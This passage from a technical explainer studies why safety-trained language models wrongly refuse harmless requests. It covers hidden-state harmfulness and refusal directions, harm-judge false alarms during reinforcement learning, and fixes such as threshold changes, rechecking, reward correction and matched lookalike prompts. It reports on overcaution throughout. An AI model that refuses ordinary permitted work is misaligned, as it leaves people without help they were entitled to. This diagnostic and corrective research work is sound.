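The policy may refuse the acid question because it represents the question as harmful, or it may represent the question as harmless and refuse anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that whether a model refuses a request doesn't always match whether it represents the request as harmful.

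The researchers examined *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each word fragment of a text. Hidden states at the end of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the full prompt, after the standard markers that close the user's turn, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers used these groups to extract two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal.

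To test whether the directions had different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the hidden states in the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them in the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", although the same shift made the model refuse the request without the added question. In a LessWrong post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers conclude that a model may internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions separate in the late layers of a Llama model and a Qwen model.

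The reverse mismatch may explain some under-refusals. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harmfulness direction learned from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most of the others. But harmful prompts in those other languages scored lower along that direction, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refused.

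A team can use this distinction by fitting a simple classifier to the policy's hidden states for requests with known labels, then applying it to the wrongly refused request. If the classifier labels the request harmful, the policy probably needs training that separates such requests from harmful ones. If it labels the request harmless, the team should look more closely at the reward given for refusing. A false alarm could plausibly produce either result, so this test can supplement the rescoring in step 2 but not replace it.

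The classifier needs to be tested separately on lookalikes. Zhao and colleagues report that a classifier built on the model's harmfulness representation performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3. But *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports unsatisfactory accuracy in separating lookalikes from harmful prompts using the internal features of recent models. The choice of layer may matter, since Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B the two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly mixed in deeper layers.

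Zhao and colleagues also found that the refusal direction was more consistent across categories of harm than the harmfulness direction. This may help explain why refusals spread from one topic to another, since training that strengthens a shared refusal signal on political requests could also affect requests about other subjects.

### Matching corrections to causes

| Cause | Correction | Main cost |
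|---|---|---|
| Runtime filter | Change its rules or threshold | More harmful requests may get through |
| False alarm | Raise the judge's threshold | More misses |
| False alarm | Add a third label | Labeling borderline cases and deciding what they earn |
| False alarm | Have a stronger judge recheck flagged answers | More computation and some extra misses |
| False alarm | Re-estimate error rates during training | Repeated human labeling |
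| No reward for answering | Add one | It also rewards harmful answers that the judge misses |
| Earlier habit | Train on good answers first | Some correct refusals may weaken |
| Spread | Add harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones | Some correct refusals are lost |

### Moving the threshold or adding a label

Raising the probability at which the judge calls an answer harmful is the cheapest correction for false alarms. If the team kept the judge's scores from its test, it can calculate the effect of a new threshold without running the judge again. Here are illustrative results for chemistry answers:

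| Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 18% |

Adjusting the threshold helps only with answers that the judge scores as doubtful. If the judge gives every answer about acids a 99% probability of harm, none of these thresholds will clear them. A separate threshold for chemistry avoids letting through more harmful answers on other topics, but the team then has to identify the topic of each training request.

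A third label, such as "controversial", helps only if doubtful answers receive a different reward from clearly harmful ones. It can also reduce rechecking, because the team can send only the controversial answers to a stronger judge, but confident false alarms then go unchecked.

### A worked example: rechecking flagged answers

A judge scores 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful chemistry answers. It flags 8% of the harmless ones and misses 5% of the harmful ones. A stronger judge rechecks every flagged answer and clears three-quarters of the false alarms.

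- False alarms at first: 10,000 × 0.08 = 800
- False alarms cleared: 800 × 0.75 = 600
- False alarms left: 200, or 2% of harmless answers

The stronger judge also rechecks the 950 harmful answers that the original judge flagged correctly. If it wrongly clears 10% of them, there are 95 new misses on top of the original 50, and the miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. In general,

new miss rate = old miss rate + (1 − old miss rate) × share of harmful flags wrongly cleared

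The recheck covers 1,750 of the 11,000 answers, or 16%. It has the same false-alarm rate as the 0.9 threshold but fewer misses, 14.5% instead of 18%. Youden's J still falls from 0.87 to 0.835, because misses rose by 9.5 percentage points and false alarms fell by only 6. J would improve only if the stronger judge wrongly cleared less than 6.3% (0.06/0.95) of the harmful answers it rechecks.

J weights false alarms and misses equally, but they may affect the trained policy differently. Under the safety-only reward from the earlier calculations, with a starting refusal rate of 2% and β at 0.05, lowering the false alarm rate from 8% to 2% lowers the refusal rate after training from 9% to 3%. If the misses are random, the policy learns to refuse harmful requests almost every time, even at a miss rate of 14.5%. Misses tied to wording that the policy can learn to produce would be more dangerous.

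If the 200 remaining false alarms include every answer to 2% of the requests, the policy will still learn to refuse those requests. The team should therefore check which false alarms remain as well as how many. Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, because Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth only about two independent ones.

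The evidence that rechecking improves training comes from mathematics. In one experiment, a small model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but the study didn't report how many incorrect answers the small model approved. A similar combination improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. A checker that was far more accurate than the standard one in tests improved training by only 0.8 points, so a more accurate checker doesn't guarantee a much better trained model.

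### Why known error rates don't fix systematic errors

When a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the reward mathematically instead of correcting individual verdicts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small labeled set and applies them to all the training data. For a harm judge, the standard correction is

corrected reward = (reward − miss rate) / J

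If the classifier flags 8% of harmless answers and passes 5% of harmful ones, the corrected reward is 1.09 for a pass and −0.06 for a flag. If the errors are random, corrected rewards average exactly 1 for harmless answers and 0 for harmful ones. The correction has to come after GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, because normalizing would otherwise cancel it.

The judge always passes refusals, so each would receive a reward of 1.09, which is more than the average for a harmless answer. To remove that advantage, the team would have to give refusals a fixed reward of 1.

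The correction fails when the judge flags every answer to the acid question. Each answer then earns −0.06 and a refusal earns 1.09, so the advantage of refusing grows from 1 to 1.15. It would still be 1.06 if refusals earned exactly 1. An average error rate for all chemistry answers doesn't show which question the judge gets wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, and leaves error rates that vary by request or change during training to future work.

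Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, which needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. Researchers estimated that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model for rechecking. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their formatting, the run scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With the errors of real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

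That correction did not help when the answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers, even though the researchers supplied the true error rate. Only rechecking the keys worked. Similarly, a team that finds harmless requests mislabeled as malicious will probably need to correct the labels directly.

### Re-estimating the judge's errors during training

A judge's error rates can change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of incorrect answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It also wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. These tests used fixed sets of answers, so they suggest that a judge could get worse during training but don't show that it will.

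People could recheck a random 10% of the flagged answers at several points in the run. In the chemistry example, that means 175 answers before the stronger judge rechecks them. If people find that 80 of these are harmless, the estimated false-alarm rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 6.7% to 9.3% if the answers are independent. This sample is big enough to detect a large change in the overall false-alarm rate, but too small to estimate a rate for each kind of chemistry question. To measure misses, people also need to check some answers that the judge passed.

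Occasional correct verdicts may not be enough to undo a strong systematic error. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, when a perfect checker was used on every tenth training step, learning that would otherwise have stalled was only slowed. The researchers had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the text that triggered the error. Once a team finds a topic that its judge always flags, replacing the judge's verdicts on that topic is safer than checking a few of them.

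### Rewarding answers and breaking earlier habits

If the judge passes good answers but refusals get the same reward, the team needs to add a reward for answering. Doing so greatly reduced refusals in the Qwen experiment. With the chemistry judge's original error rates, an unconditional bonus for answering must be between 0.08 and 0.95 to favor answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, provided the rates are the same for every request.

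If the starting model almost never answers a certain request, reinforcement learning will have few answers to reward, and a KL penalty will help preserve the habit of refusing. It therefore makes sense to fine-tune the model on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues' results with Llama 2 7B show that this can work well. After fine-tuning on 500 correctly labeled examples, 100 of them harmless lookalikes, the model answered 66.0% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 26.5%. Its share of safe responses on a group of harmful test sets fell from 99.8% to 97.9%. After the same training, Gemma 7B answered slightly fewer of the hard prompts, down from 62.3% to 58.1%, but more of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 69.8% to 80.9%. A team that tested Gemma on only one of these two sets could draw the wrong conclusion.

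Preference training can also correct over-refusal left by an earlier stage. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models in Hausa and found that adding preference training after supervised fine-tuning reduced wrong refusals to 11%, while the models still refused every harmful test prompt. But the quality of the refusals fell, and 94% to 95% of them received a low rating. The training examples had taught the models to prefer refusing a harmful request over complying, but not to refuse in fluent Hausa.

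### Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones

When refusal has spread from correctly labeled examples, changing the judge's threshold will do little. The team needs harmless training prompts close enough to the harmful ones that the policy has to learn the difference. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 ordinary prompts with 248 made by removing the harmful intent from the training prompts. The results for reinforcement learning were:

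| Training data added to the harmful prompts | Refuses hard OR-Bench prompts | Answers HEx-PHI harmful prompts | Answers SORRY-Bench harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 16.8% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 ordinary prompts | 98.5% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| 248 matched prompts | 57.1% | 9.7% | 25.3% |

The matched prompts prevented many more wrong refusals with about 1% as many examples, but the model also answered more harmful prompts. It still refused over half of the hard harmless prompts, so matching reduced the spread of wrong refusals but didn't eliminate it. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases, so some of the additional "answers" may be safe responses that steer away from the request.

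López-Ávila and colleagues measured the trade-off on 1,539 pairs of similar political requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request. After they added about 5,000 harmless requests built as counterparts to harmful ones, wrong refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% and correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The policy wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. That trade-off may be good for political persuasion but terrible for weapons. The results come from one model and one random seed.

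The source of the example answers may also matter. When the same researchers replaced another model's answers to general harmless requests with checked answers from the policy's own starting model, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses increased modestly. The two sets of requests were nearly identical, but both the source of the answers and the checking changed, so either could explain the improvement.

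Adding a few lookalikes to a large dataset may achieve little. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds XSTest's 250 safe prompts to its 21,000 training examples, and compares this with a separate stage before refusal training that pushes the hidden states of harmful prompts and lookalikes apart. The table gives the share of OR-Bench prompts that each model answered:

| Model | No correction | Lookalikes added | Separate stage |
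|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

The separate stage worked better on all three models. Its effect on safety was small or positive, but Llama 3's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on one set of science questions and from 45% to 39% on another. The lookalikes may have helped less here than in Xue and colleagues' experiment because they made up only about 1% of the data, or because they weren't derived from the harmful training prompts.

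Chen and colleagues instead changed the gradient updates. For each lookalike, their method removes the part of the gradient that lies in the main directions of the harmful gradients. It also pushes the hidden states of lookalikes and harmful prompts apart. With this method, Llama 2 7B answered 77.0% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples. Gemma 7B answered 70.1%, compared with 58.1%, and safety scores were slightly better. The method requires a separate gradient for each example, and the researchers tested it with supervised fine-tuning on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. A team using a harm judge as a reward would have to adapt the method to reinforcement learning, but could add matched prompts to its training set without changing the algorithm.
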